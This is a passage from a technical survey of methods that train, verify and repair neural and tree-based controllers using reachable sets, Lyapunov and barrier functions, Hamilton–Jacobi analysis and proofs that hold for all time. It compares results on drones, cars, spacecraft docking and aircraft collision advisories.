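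A third suite, *safe control gym*, would suit a follow-up to VSRL better. It provides cart-pole and quadrotor tasks in a physics simulator, along with explicit equations of motion and safety constraints. A researcher could fit the neural dynamics model to the equations, train and verify a controller against that model, and then test it in the simulator. The task definitions would be public, other methods could use the same start region, and the results would show any gap between the verified model and the simulator.

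## Other methods that train or repair controllers with reachability

Other methods that use reachable sets to produce safer controllers differ mainly in when the verifier runs. In some, as in VSRL, it runs during training, and its bounds shape the controller. In others, it runs on a finished controller, and a second program uses the failed parts of the proof to repair that controller.

### Training against perturbed inputs

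VSRL assumes that the controller receives the exact state. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) trains controllers to cope with slightly wrong state readings. It starts from deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard algorithm that trains two networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the controller. The critic estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state, and training adjusts the actor towards actions for which the critic estimates a higher reward.

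In the set-based version, the program replaces each state with a zonotope that contains every reading within ε of the true value in each variable. It passes the zonotope through the actor, which gives a set containing every action the controller might choose for those readings. It then passes both sets through the critic to get a set of reward estimates. The machine carries out only the action at the centre of the action set, so training needs no model of the dynamics.

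If the critic's set has centre c and width d, and y is the target for its estimate, the critic's loss is

$$\tfrac12\,(c-y)^2+\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\ln d .$$

The first term is the usual one. The second, with a weight set by η, makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the reading. Training the actor similarly raises the critic's estimate at the centre while narrowing the sets of actions and estimates.

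Because of the logarithm, halving the width lowers the loss by the same amount however narrow the set already is, so there is always an incentive to narrow it further. For example, if a controller has one weight, a gain g that multiplies its reading, then reading errors of up to ε give a set of actions 2gε wide. If the reward term is ½(g − 1)², reward alone would set g to 1. Adding 0.09 times the logarithm of the width moves the best gain to 0.9, a slightly gentler response. But if g drops below 0.1, the logarithm outweighs the reward and training drives g to zero, where sensor errors have no effect because the controller no longer responds to its readings. With a factor above 0.25, this happens from any positive starting value.

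Wendl and colleagues verified their controllers for input errors up to nine times as large as those that controllers from standard training could tolerate. In a navigation task, small input errors sent a standard controller's trajectories into an obstacle, but they proved that their own controller avoided it.

The training loss does not account for obstacles and covers only one decision at a time, so a controller could respond very steadily to noisy readings and still steer into a wall. A separate reachability analysis after training therefore provides the proof of safety. Narrow action sets make that analysis easier because they slow the growth of the boxes from step to step.

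CAROL (2023) is an earlier method that trains controllers for certified robustness. It learns a model of the environment, passes sets of perturbed states through the model and the controller, and uses the resulting bounds in training. Its certificate is a lower bound on the total reward under perturbation, which guarantees safety only if the reward function gives every unsafe run a total below that bound.

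### Reachable sets as the only training signal

Chaudhury and colleagues trained their vehicle controller from its boxes, without any reward, using a method they call relaxed verification. The verifier is relaxed in that it computes one box per step and doesn't split the start region. This makes it fast enough to run again during operation, when obstacles or goals may have changed. Its bounds are loose for an ordinary controller, so they train the controller to keep them tight.

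In one of their comparisons, a simple controller was harder to verify than a complicated one. For the vehicle that has to pass two obstacles, they also trained an affine controller, whose action is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. Its sampled runs avoided both obstacles, but its boxes overlapped one of them, while the boxes of a neural controller with three hidden layers missed both. An affine controller adds no relaxation error of its own, but it uses the same weights in every state. The network can respond differently in different states, which probably helped it keep the trajectories close together.

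Their largest system is a drone with six state variables that has to fly past two spheres to a goal. The proof covers eight seconds of flight, in 20 steps of 0.4 seconds. The start region is one unit wide in each position and speed variable. If the drone kept its initial speed, the spread in speed alone would widen the range of positions by eight units, so the controller has to draw the trajectories together. Eight seconds is far longer than the one second that VSRL verified for its planar quadrotor, which also has six variables. But the controller here sets the drone's acceleration directly, so it never has to tilt the drone to move sideways and can't tip it over.

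A further vehicle experiment penalized the change from one box to the next late in the run. The box at step 23 then lay inside the box at step 22, which makes the step-22 box forward invariant, so the vehicle stays in it for all time. This box is about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, and it contains nearly all of the goal region, which is 1 unit across. The proof therefore shows that the vehicle stays near the goal, but not that it stops there.

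### Bounds fast enough for planning

Shen and Chou's tool DiffReach computes bounds for training and for planning while a robot is moving. It uses Taylor models for the equations of motion and CROWN for networks, so it has to pass results between the two at every control step. Earlier tools that combine the two methods convert these results to intervals, which loses the relation between the variables. DiffReach requires CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, like the parallel lines that enclose a ReLU in a zonotope. The network's output is then bounded by a linear function plus an interval, which is already a simple Taylor model.

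Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with CROWN bounds computed jointly over ten steps of a neural dynamics model. CROWN's sets were slightly tighter, but DiffReach was about 100 times as fast. Some of the time saved can be used to tighten the bounds. In one test, splitting the start box into eight cells cut the volume of the reachable sets from 92 to 28 and raised the computing time from 2 to 5 milliseconds. Twenty gradient steps cut the volume to 18 but took 108 milliseconds.

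Their test with 72 state variables measured only the bounds, with no trained controller. It simulated six drones linked by spring-like forces for 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, with errors of up to 0.05 in every initial position and speed. In the position variables, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times the size of the sets found by sampling, and the computation took 0.2 seconds. A ten-joint robot arm was harder to bound, even with only 40 state variables. The computed range for its hand was 0.84 units wide in one direction, compared with 0.48 from sampling. Splitting into 512 cells narrowed the computed range only to 0.74.

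Shen and Chou trained models and controllers for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and for a robot pushing a T-shaped object. The quadrotor's continuous-time bounds became unreliable over long horizons. At five times the usual horizon, their median volume was 18.6 times the sampled volume, excluding trajectories whose bounds had become infinite. Splitting the start box in the three rotation angles reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of trajectories with infinite bounds from 42% to 24%.

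To plan, the program samples many action sequences and bounds the states each could reach. It scores each sequence on progress towards the goal, with a penalty if its reachable sets overlap the unsafe set. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, then plans again. In simulations with large disturbances, this planner succeeded more often than one that ignored reachable sets and used an ordinary model.

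Shen and Chou also ran the planner on a Kuka robot arm that pushed the T-shaped object across a table. It replanned about ten times a second, or five times with gradient refinement, which shows that the bounds are fast enough for a real robot. They describe this evaluation as qualitative and give no failure rate for it. The guarantee applies to the learned dynamics, as it does in VSRL.

A planner of this kind can discover a problem only on reaching it. If the sets for every candidate overlap an obstacle, the penalty worsens every candidate's score, but the planner still picks the one with the best score. VSRL completes its proof before the drone takes off, so an operator can refuse to launch from a cell that has not passed.

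### Training towards states that can still reach the goal

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) compute reachable sets before any training. They first plan one safe trajectory to the goal, then work backwards along it. At each step, they find a set of states from which some permitted action leads into the next set along the trajectory, whatever the disturbance.

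Suppose a vehicle on a line can move by up to 1 unit per step, a disturbance can shift it by up to 0.1, and it must finish in [−0.5, 0.5]. To guarantee this, it must aim for [−0.4, 0.4], which it can reach from anywhere in [−1.4, 1.4]. One step earlier, it must aim for [−1.3, 1.3] and can start from anywhere in [−2.3, 2.3]. Any error in computing these sets must make them too small rather than too large, because a state wrongly included might have no safe action. FABRIC, described earlier, works backwards from the unsafe set and needs the opposite kind of approximation.

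They then train one network per time step to move states from that step's set towards the centre of the next. For each step, they draw 40 states at random and 60 near the edge of the set, where steering back is hardest, and train on 70 of the 100. The loss rises sharply for any sampled state that would miss the next set. The network's structure makes it output the planned action when the vehicle is exactly on the planned trajectory.

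The sets guarantee that a safe action exists, but training on 70 states doesn't guarantee that the network will choose one everywhere. Xu and colleagues state that the trained controller has no formal guarantee, and they consider reachability tools impractical for tracking tasks with many steps. Their sets could still make safety much easier to prove. A verifier would only have to show, one step at a time, that the network sends every state in one set into the next. Each check would start from a known set, so errors in the bounds would not build up along the horizon.

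They rely on statistics instead. In their example, a car with three state variables and time steps of 0.05 seconds has to steer between three obstacles. In each of three cases, all 1,000 simulated runs were safe and reached the target. Conformal prediction gives a 99.9% probability that one more run will succeed, averaged over possible sets of 1,000 test runs. At 95% confidence, the same runs rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. The guarantee also assumes that each step's disturbance is random and independent of the others. The simulated disturbances were three times as large as the stated limits, but a steady disturbance in one direction could still be worse.

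Anyone repeating the test will first need to correct two of the three printed start points. The point (4, 0.5) lies inside an obstacle, and (0.5, 4.5) lies outside the driving area, which is only two units high.

### Decision trees, which are easier to bound

The simplest way to use a verifier after training is to score the controller. He et al. did this for the wheeled robot described in the previous section, checking one decision at a time and making no corrections. A designer who gets a poor score still has to find a way to improve the controller.

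VESPA, the method of König and colleagues, uses failed proofs to choose where further training starts. Its controllers are decision trees, so it also avoids much of the difficulty of bounding a neural network. A tree divides the state space into box-shaped regions and assigns one action to each. When a reachable box crosses several regions, the verifier cuts it along their borders so that each piece has a single known action.

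Only the dynamics add error directly, and the error is small. In the pole-balancing task, a typical box after one step was at most 0.02% wider than necessary in any variable. The difficulty is the number of pieces, since each can split again at the next step. The program discards any piece that lies inside another with the same action, but most pole-balancing runs still exhausted the computer's memory.

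With bounds this tight, an unproved region is usually unsafe. In the task where a car has to climb out of a valley, 98.6% of the unproved start regions contained a state from which the car failed to reach the top in time. For the neural controllers compared with VSRL, much of the unproved region showed no failures.

König and colleagues also tested whether a high return indicates a safe controller. They chose six tree-based controllers for the pole, each with an average return of at least 490 out of 500. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof stopped at step 27. Another of the six failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled start states. In ten million samples, the number Wu and colleagues used, such a controller would fail about once on average, with a 30% chance of no failures.

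The VESPA paper places VSRL among methods that train on failures where the verifier finds them, whereas VESPA traces each failure back to an earlier state and starts training runs there. That description fits VSRL only partly, because VSRL assigns its bound loss to start cells and its gradient reaches back over the last segment. In the pole task, VESPA backtracks ten steps, which could still reveal a mistake that a short VSRL segment would miss.

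### Changing only the decisions that cause a failure

ReachECO repairs a controller without further training. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to differentiable weightless controllers, which are logic circuits trained by gradient descent. Such a circuit first compares each state variable with a series of thresholds. These thresholds divide the state space into a finite number of boxes, called policy cells, and the controller takes the same action everywhere in a cell.

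The program follows boxes forward from the start region until it finds one where the controller's action leads into the unsafe set. It then looks for another action. Suppose a car is 7 units from a wall with a speed of 3. At each step, it either keeps its speed or brakes to reduce it by 1, then moves forward by its new speed. The original controller keeps the car's speed at 3, so the distance falls to 4, then 1, and the car crashes on the third step.

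At a distance of 1, braking is too late, because the car would still move 2 units. The program records this state as lost and goes back one step. At a distance of 4, it must now find two safe steps in a row. Braking twice takes the car to a distance of 2 and then 1, with a speed of 1, so the program finds a repair. A rule that only blocked the last action before the crash would have found no repair, because every action at a distance of 1 led to a crash.

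For each repair, the program records which actions would be safe in each box. Two repairs can require different actions in the same policy cell, so a constraint solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the records. It favours actions close to the original ones. If no such combination exists, the program goes back further. Once it has a solution, it adds a small circuit that corrects the actions in the repaired cells only. It then resumes verification from the earliest step that the repair could affect.

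Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the program returns as safe is safe for the verified number of steps, including the motion between steps. If the boxes at one step all lie within those of the previous step, the guarantee has no time limit. They also prove that the procedure always ends, under assumptions that include a finite list of actions. If it tries every possible action, it finds a repair whenever there is one that the verifier's bounds can confirm. VSRL has no comparable guarantee.

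The first task is cruise control, where the two state variables are the distance to the car in front and the relative speed. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

The search was practical partly because the designers could limit it to one candidate action, full braking. On the full start region, it sometimes had to look 11 or more steps ahead, which was infeasible with 11 candidate actions. With only full braking to try, verification and repair took 19 seconds on average. On a smaller start region, the search with 11 actions took 29 seconds when the program recorded lost states and 163 seconds when it did not. Full braking is an obvious choice for a car behind another car, but a drone among obstacles may not have an emergency action that is nearly always right.

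In the second task, a spacecraft has to dock without exceeding a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. The analysis ran for more than 850 steps, until every box had reached the goal. One of the three controllers was unsafe in about 24% of sampled runs from the start region. ReachECO repaired it in just over an hour by changing 3,309 policy cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The controller's average reward rose from 3.00 to 3.06. Another controller passed unchanged. In ARCH-COMP 2025, no tool could verify the full start region of a smaller version of this task, but those tools had to work with a neural controller that the organisers supplied.

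In the third task, a car had driven safely past two obstacles in all 1,000 sampled runs, but the safety proof for its controller failed at step 3. ReachECO changed only 39 policy cells, in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed verification. Sampled runs almost never entered some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues note that the changes to those cells may have fixed rare failures or may only have compensated for loose bounds.

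### Easier controllers and local repairs

Trees and circuits made of policy cells remove the error that comes from bounding a network, and so far they seem to earn only slightly less reward than neural controllers. In the docking task, the three circuits earned 1% to 3% less than the competition's neural controller before any repair. In the cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues also repaired conventional ReLU controllers by alternating verification with further training. That took 1,760 seconds on average, compared with 2 seconds for ReachECO, when both had an exact description of the states from which a crash is inevitable. The two methods also used different verifiers, so the difference in time is not due to the controllers alone.

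These controllers also scale poorly with the number of state variables. With ten thresholds per variable, a policy has 121 cells for two state variables and about three trillion for twelve. The verifier only has to visit the cells that the boxes reach, but that number also grows quickly when the start region is wide in many variables. The pole-balancing and docking tasks have four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the most important challenge ahead. ReLU networks have no fixed grid, and VSRL's controllers for the 12-variable quadrotor show that training can make them easy enough to bound, although only for 15 steps.

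An advantage of local repair is that it changes the controller's action only in the corrected cell, while a training update can change it in every state. Kresse and colleagues fine-tuned cruise controllers for another 200,000 steps with knowledge of only the unsafe set. None became safe in all sampled runs, and the reward collapsed for some controllers.

Repair works best when the original controller is nearly right. If a drone approaches a row of posts from the wrong side, correcting it cell by cell could take a very large number of changes, while training could shift the whole path. A designer could combine the two by training against bounds until only a few start cells fail and then repairing those, instead of training extra controllers as VSRL does. For a ReLU controller, however, the repair would need a verifier that can handle the patched network. In the cruise-control comparison, another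 repair tool patched a ReLU controller, but the verifier did not support the patched network, so nobody could confirm that it was safe.

### How the results compare

The table gives the largest system or longest horizon for each method that has one. It leaves out set-based reinforcement learning, whose main result is the size of the input errors it can tolerate, and He and colleagues' robot, whose check covers only one decision.

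| Method | Guarantee | Dynamics | State variables | Horizon | Reward reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSRL | Proof for every start state | Neural, discrete time | 6 and 12 | 50 steps (1 s) and 15 steps (0.3 s) | Yes |
| Relaxed verification, Chaudhury and colleagues | Proof for every start state | Equations, discrete time | 6 | 20 steps (8 s) | No, training uses none |
| DiffReach, Shen and Chou | Bounds on each plan or run from a small box | Neural or equations, discrete or continuous time | 12 in training, 72 in a test of the bounds | 100 steps (2 s) in the 72-variable test | Tracking error and success rate |
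| Backward sets, Xu and colleagues | Statistical, 99.9% for one further run | Equations, discrete time, random disturbance | 3 | Number of steps not stated | No, training uses none |
| VESPA, König and colleagues | Proof for every start state | Equations, discrete time | 4 (pole) and 2 (valley) | At least 92.7 steps on average, and 200 steps | Yes |
| ReachECO, Kresse and colleagues | Proof for every start state, including between steps | Equations, continuous time | 2 (cruise control) and 4 (docking) | All time, and more than 850 steps until docked | Yes |

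The horizons can't be ranked because the step lengths and tasks differ. Chaudhury and colleagues' 20 steps cover eight times as much time as VSRL's 50, and their drone can't tip over. In VESPA's 200-step task, the car only has to reach the top of a hill in time, with no obstacles on the way. The verifier's boxes shrink when a spacecraft approaches slowly and then stops, so 850 steps of that task may be easier to verify than 15 steps of a quadrotor that starts next to the ground.

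The start regions differ just as much. In the cruise-control task, the region covers about 96% of the states that are within 100 units of the car in front and from which a crash is still avoidable. In Chaudhury and colleagues' main vehicle task, each variable starts within 0.1 of a fixed value. Most of the proofs model the system with equations, while VSRL's proof uses a small network that approximates the equations.

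Chaudhury, Shen, König and their co-authors all cite VSRL, but none reports results for it on a shared task. VSRL would be easiest to compare with relaxed verification, because both train neural controllers with CROWN bounds. Running both methods on VSRL's planar quadrotor, with the same network sizes and computing time, would show whether the reward term, the horizon curriculum and the splitting produce a larger verified region than a loss based on the boxes alone.

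## Safety after the verified horizon ends

A controller can pass a K-step proof even when a collision at step K + 1 is already unavoidable. Suppose a car starts between 0 and 0.5 metres along a road and drives at 10 metres per second towards a wall at 10.8 metres. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop, but its controller never brakes. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so after ten steps the car is between 10 and 10.5 metres along the road. A verifier can therefore prove all ten steps safe, even though the car is now too close to the wall to stop. By step 11 it has hit the wall, wherever it started.

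At the start, the car could still have stopped in time. By step 1 it has at most 9.8 metres left and needs 10 to stop, so no action in the last nine of the ten verified steps could have stopped it in time. This controller would fail verification over a longer horizon, but one that made the same mistake later would still pass.

### What 500 safe steps establish

Wu and colleagues reply that none of their ten million sampled runs, which continue to step 500, broke a safety limit. If one start state in a million led to a crash just after step K, about ten of those runs would have crashed, so such crashes are almost certainly rarer than one in a million.

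Stopping the runs at step 500 matters more for some tasks than for others. A drone that has settled into a hover by step 500 will probably still be hovering at step 5,000, but a moving obstacle could reach it in the meantime. The runs also use the same dynamics model as the proof, so they would not show whether a real drone takes longer to stop than the model predicts.

### Returning to the start region

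The simplest way to extend a K-step proof to all time is to show that the system comes back to where it started. Let $R_k$ be the reachable set after k steps from the start region $S_0$, and suppose that

$$R_k\subseteq S_{\text{safe}}\ \text{ for } k=1,\dots,K \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_K\subseteq S_0 .$$

Then the system is safe forever, by induction. The first condition covers steps 1 to K. At step K the state is in $S_0$ again, so the same argument covers steps K + 1 to 2K, and so on. The verifier's boxes can replace the exact sets, because if the box at step K fits inside $S_0$, so does the exact set it contains.

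This return condition is easier to meet than one-step invariance, because the system may leave $S_0$ before returning. Suppose a vehicle on a line starts with a position p and a speed v that each lie between −1 and 1. No controller can keep it in that box at every step, since a vehicle at p = 1 that is moving outwards cannot stop instantly. But if the controller continuously applies an acceleration of −p − 2v, the position stays between −1.22 and 1.22, and after 1.3 seconds the vehicle is back in the box from every start state. If there are walls at −1.5 and 1.5, a proof that covers 1.3 seconds is therefore enough to show that the vehicle never hits them.

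One-step invariance therefore needs sets with other shapes. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a controller until the next reachable set lies inside the current one. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope in which some coefficients can only be −1 or 1, so it can describe regions with dents or separate pieces. The demonstration uses a vehicle model whose only states are position and speed, and a controller with one hidden layer of three neurons. The initial controller failed the condition, and training took 625 iterations to meet it.

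VSRL looks up a controller only once, at the start of the run. With the return condition, the program would repeat the lookup every K steps, and the new cell's proof would cover the next K steps. The final boxes must lie inside cells that have a proof, so the safety argument can fail if any box reaches even one unverified cell.

A return proof also limits the effect of model error. If the boxes include an allowance for the error and still return to $S_0$, the error can grow for at most K steps at a time.

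### Moving obstacles and goals

The induction fails when obstacles move, because the proof for steps 1 to K uses their positions at those steps, and they have moved by the time the drone returns to $S_0$. The induction still works if the obstacles repeat their motion every K steps, or if the designer treats everywhere they will ever be as unsafe.

It also fails in tasks where the vehicle must reach a goal and stay there. VSRL's planar quadrotor starts near the origin and flies to (0.6, 0.6), so a good controller never brings it back. Lane following seems more suitable because the car's state is relative to the lane, but the designer would have to include the cruising speed in the start region. That region contains only speeds up to 0.5, so a car that settles at a higher speed would never return to it.

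If the drone has to reach a goal, a safe invariant set I around the goal can replace $S_0$. The verifier proves that steps 1 to K are safe and that the box at step K lies inside I. A separate one-step proof shows that every step from a state in I ends in I, so the drone never leaves. The drone could switch to a simpler hovering controller when it enters I, provided the one-step proof is for that controller. One second may be too short for VSRL's planar drone to reach I, because from the farthest start it would have to cover 1.3 units and slow down. K would probably have to increase.

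### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function is a common way to find such a set. It assigns each state a number V(s), similar to an energy, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If G is one step of the closed loop and B is a box around the goal, Li and colleagues give a condition that a verifier can check for every s in B:

$$\big(V(G(s))\le(1-\kappa)V(s)\ \text{ and }\ G(s)\in B\big)\quad\text{or}\quad V(s)\ge\rho .$$

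Here κ is a number between 0 and 1. If the condition holds, the states in B with V below ρ form an invariant set. The next state from any of them is still in B and has a lower V, so it is also in the set. V shrinks by at least a fraction κ at each step, so the system also converges to the goal. For the corridor drone that halved its distance from the centre line, V = x² works with κ = 0.75.

The "or" limits the test to the curved set inside B. Without it, the verifier would also test the corners of B, where the controller may fail even though the curved set is invariant.

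A similar condition covers disturbances that increase V by at most ν in one step. From a state with V ≤ ρ, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν, which does not exceed ρ as long as ν ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the state stays in the set if disturbances increase V by at most 0.1 per step.

The check is hardest close to the goal, where V and its decrease approach zero, so even slightly loose bounds can fail to show that V decreases. In continuous time, Li and colleagues leave a small region around the goal out of the check and prove that the system enters this region and stays there. Their worked example is the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables.

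### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is positive inside the set that the system must not leave and zero on its boundary. In continuous time, the condition is that

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h \quad\text{wherever } h\ge 0,$$

for some α > 0. The system may approach the boundary, but the permitted speed of approach falls to zero as h does. Unlike a Lyapunov function, h does not have to lead the system to a goal. For a control barrier function, it is enough that some available action meets the condition in each state. That proves a safe action exists, but not that a given neural controller will choose it, so designers often add a filter that replaces any action that breaks the condition.

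For the car, the distance to the wall is not a valid control barrier function. The brakes change the speed, not the position, so a car at the wall with any forward speed has no action that keeps it out. A better choice subtracts the stopping distance:

$$h = 10.8 - x - \frac{v^2}{2\cdot 5}.$$

Under full braking, the distance left and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant and the condition holds. A car that starts at x = 0 has h = 0.8, and after one step without braking it has h = −0.2. A filter with α = 1 would make this car brake immediately at 4.6 m/s², while one with α = 10 would let it start braking at 1 m/s².

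The formula for h is easy to find with one wall and one speed, but it is not obvious for a drone with tilt, limited thrust and several obstacles. Lin and colleagues describe constructing a barrier and ensuring that a permitted action always exists as key difficulties for these methods. They add that a barrier designed to tolerate sensor errors may not exist if the errors are too large. Hu and colleagues' method chooses safe actions for neural dynamics models during operation, and they prepare a related function offline so that a safe action is always available.

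Other researchers train h as a neural network. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, start with a pretrained controller, then alternate between training it and verifying a neural barrier function. Verification has been the bottleneck. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, report that earlier continuous-time work had verified such functions only for controllers with a single linear layer.

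### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which Lin and colleagues used in their aircraft and rover studies, computes the safe set instead of asking the designer to guess it. If ℓ(s) is the distance from the unsafe set, negative inside it, a discrete-time version of the calculation starts with $V_0=\ell$ and repeats

$$V_{j+1}(s)=\min\Big(\ell(s),\ \max_{a}\,\min_{d}\,V_j\big(f(s,a,d)\big)\Big),$$

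where a is the action, d is the disturbance and f gives the next state. This V measures safety, so it is unrelated to the Lyapunov function above. A positive $V_j(s)$ means that some choice of actions avoids danger for j steps whatever the disturbances do. To check a fixed controller, the program uses that controller's action and drops the maximum.

If the values stop changing as the horizon grows, the right actions can keep the system in the set of states with V > 0 forever, so a finite calculation gives a guarantee for all time. For example, the car with 8 metres left at 10 metres a second counts as safe over a one-second horizon, because it travels only 7.5 metres in that time under full braking. Over two seconds it travels 10 metres and crashes, so it counts as unsafe. Any car at this speed or below can stop within two seconds, so extending the horizon further doesn't change the values.

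*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes forward sets as mainly useful for a particular worst-case start region, while backward sets show in general which states are safe. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, use both on systems where the dynamics model and the controller are neural networks, as in VSRL. They first compute forward sets from the start region and, if these overlap the unsafe set, work backwards from it to find which start states the controller can still keep safe. They assume model error always pushes the system towards danger, but they estimate the limits of that error from validation data, so the result is only as reliable as that estimate.

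The size of the grid limits the method to systems with few state variables, and the systems in Lin and colleagues' case studies each have three. For the taxiing aircraft, calculations on a grid of about a million points took two seconds or less on a graphics card. For the rover, bounding the neural controller's actions at 100 million combinations of state and time took about 30 minutes, and the reachability calculation took about 20 seconds.

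### Checking a network against a proven strategy

Engineers have already proved many control strategies safe for all time without neural networks. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, transfers such a proof to a network. It begins with a control envelope, a rule that gives the set of permitted actions A(s) in each state. An envelope for a car might always permit full braking and permit other accelerations only when enough distance remains. In differential dynamic logic, which describes programs that interact with continuous motion, the safety statement has the form

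$$\text{start}\rightarrow\big[(\text{control};\ \text{motion})^{*}\big]\ \text{safe}.$$

The star means any number of repetitions, so the statement has no time limit. A person proves it with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, using an invariant set I. The network then has to meet a condition on single decisions:

$$\pi(s)\in A(s)\quad\text{for every } s\in I.$$

If the network stays within the envelope, the envelope's proof applies to the network as well. The verifier doesn't have to follow a trajectory or bound a dynamics model, because that proof already covers the system's motion.

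For the car at the wall, the envelope could permit an acceleration a if the car can still stop in time after 0.1 seconds of it:

$$x+0.1v+0.005a+\frac{(v+0.1a)^2}{10}\le 10.8 .$$

A car travelling at 10 metres per second must brake at about 1 m/s² or harder at x = 0, and at about 3.5 m/s² or harder at x = 0.5. The controller that never brakes fails this check immediately, although it passed the ten-step proof.

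The squared speed makes the condition nonlinear, but most network verifiers accept only linear ones. Teuber and colleagues built a second tool, Mosaic, which approximates the condition with linear pieces, runs one of these verifiers, and then checks any apparent failure against the exact formula. Mosaic also avoids checking the same inputs repeatedly. In their aircraft study, a simple expansion of the condition could have produced up to 39 trillion separate queries, while Mosaic needed about 19,000.

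That study concerns networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Each possible previous piece of advice has its own network, with 270 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Teuber and colleagues examined eight networks for an intruder in level flight and proved two of them safe, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe. In one case, a network told the pilot to climb and then reversed its advice, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. A partial search with climbing or descending intruders also found failures in the two networks proved safe for level intruders.

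In a smaller study, an airship controller performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

According to Teuber and colleagues, related work on guarantees without a time limit had not gone beyond 30 neurons in similar settings, so 270 neurons was a large step. The method still needs an envelope already proved safe. Such envelopes exist for following a car and avoiding aircraft, but a drone among arbitrary obstacles would need a new one.

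### Verifying again during operation

A program can also repeat the finite-horizon proof while the machine is running. The start region is then a small box around the current state, and the states reachable from it are much easier to bound than those reachable from all of $S_0$. But the program needs a safe fallback for when a check fails, and by then it may be too late to stop the machine.

One solution is to verify the fallback in advance. Each plan consists of m steps under the neural controller followed by a braking manoeuvre that ends in a safe hover. While the drone carries out the m steps, the program tries to verify the next plan, starting from a box that contains every state the drone could be in when those steps end. The drone switches to the new plan if the check succeeds in time, and otherwise brakes as the old plan specifies. Once the first plan has been verified, the drone always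 has a verified way to stop, so it stays safe for as long as hovering is safe, which may not be the case if obstacles can move.

Each check has to finish within m steps, which is 0.2 seconds if m = 10 and each step lasts 0.02 seconds. If braking takes half a second, the proof has to cover 35 steps, made up of those 10 plus 25 for braking. A larger m gives the verifier more time but also a longer horizon to bound. By default, alpha,beta-CROWN keeps refining its bounds for up to 360 seconds. Li and colleagues explain how to lower this limit or stop after a single round, which gives looser bounds quickly.

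*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* reduces the computation needed to bound the reachable states when a controller solves an optimisation problem at each step to satisfy a barrier condition. A neural network imitates the controller, and simulating one trajectory of a larger system then gives a box containing the reachable states at each moment, without solving the optimisation problems again.

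Very large networks need a different approach. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) states that reachability analysis is limited to controllers with hundreds of neurons, while the planners it considers have millions. Its method leaves the planner unverified and adds a small, verified controller that keeps the robot close to the planned path. The proof then covers only the small controller and the space around the path.

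A planner can also make sure it always has a safe plan by requiring every plan to end in an invariant set, where some action always keeps the system inside. When it finds nothing better, it can extend the old plan by one such action. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) computes such sets offline for neural dynamics models.

A fallback has to start while it can still prevent a failure. For the rover whose position estimates get worse in the dark, Lin and colleagues first found the states from which it could crash even with its headlights on. They then calculated how long it could drive in the dark before errors in those estimates might bring it to one of those states, and set the headlights to come on by then. In simulation, the rover avoided collisions from start states that had previously led to them.

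### Choosing between a finite proof and an invariant set

A K-step proof is enough when the danger ends within K steps, as when a spacecraft docks or a drone passes its last obstacle and lands. The designer should check that nothing can cause harm after step K, including the vehicle's speed on arrival.

An invariant set is the better aim when the task has no natural end. Teuber and colleagues point out that a cruise controller's safety must not depend on the length of the trip. Designers are most likely to find such a set when the system has few state variables, the equations of motion are known and the machine settles into a steady state. Lane keeping and hovering fit this description better than flight through a crowded space.

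A finite-horizon proof and an invariant set work well together when a difficult journey ends in a simple state. The proof covers the flight past the obstacles, and the invariant set covers the hover at the end. If the flight is too long for one proof, repeated checks with a verified stop can cover it in parts, but the horizon K must be at least as long as the stopping manoeuvre. A drone that flies at 1 metre per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 0.2 seconds to stop, plus the time to tilt. That would use most of the 0.3 seconds that VSRL verified for its 3D quadrotor.
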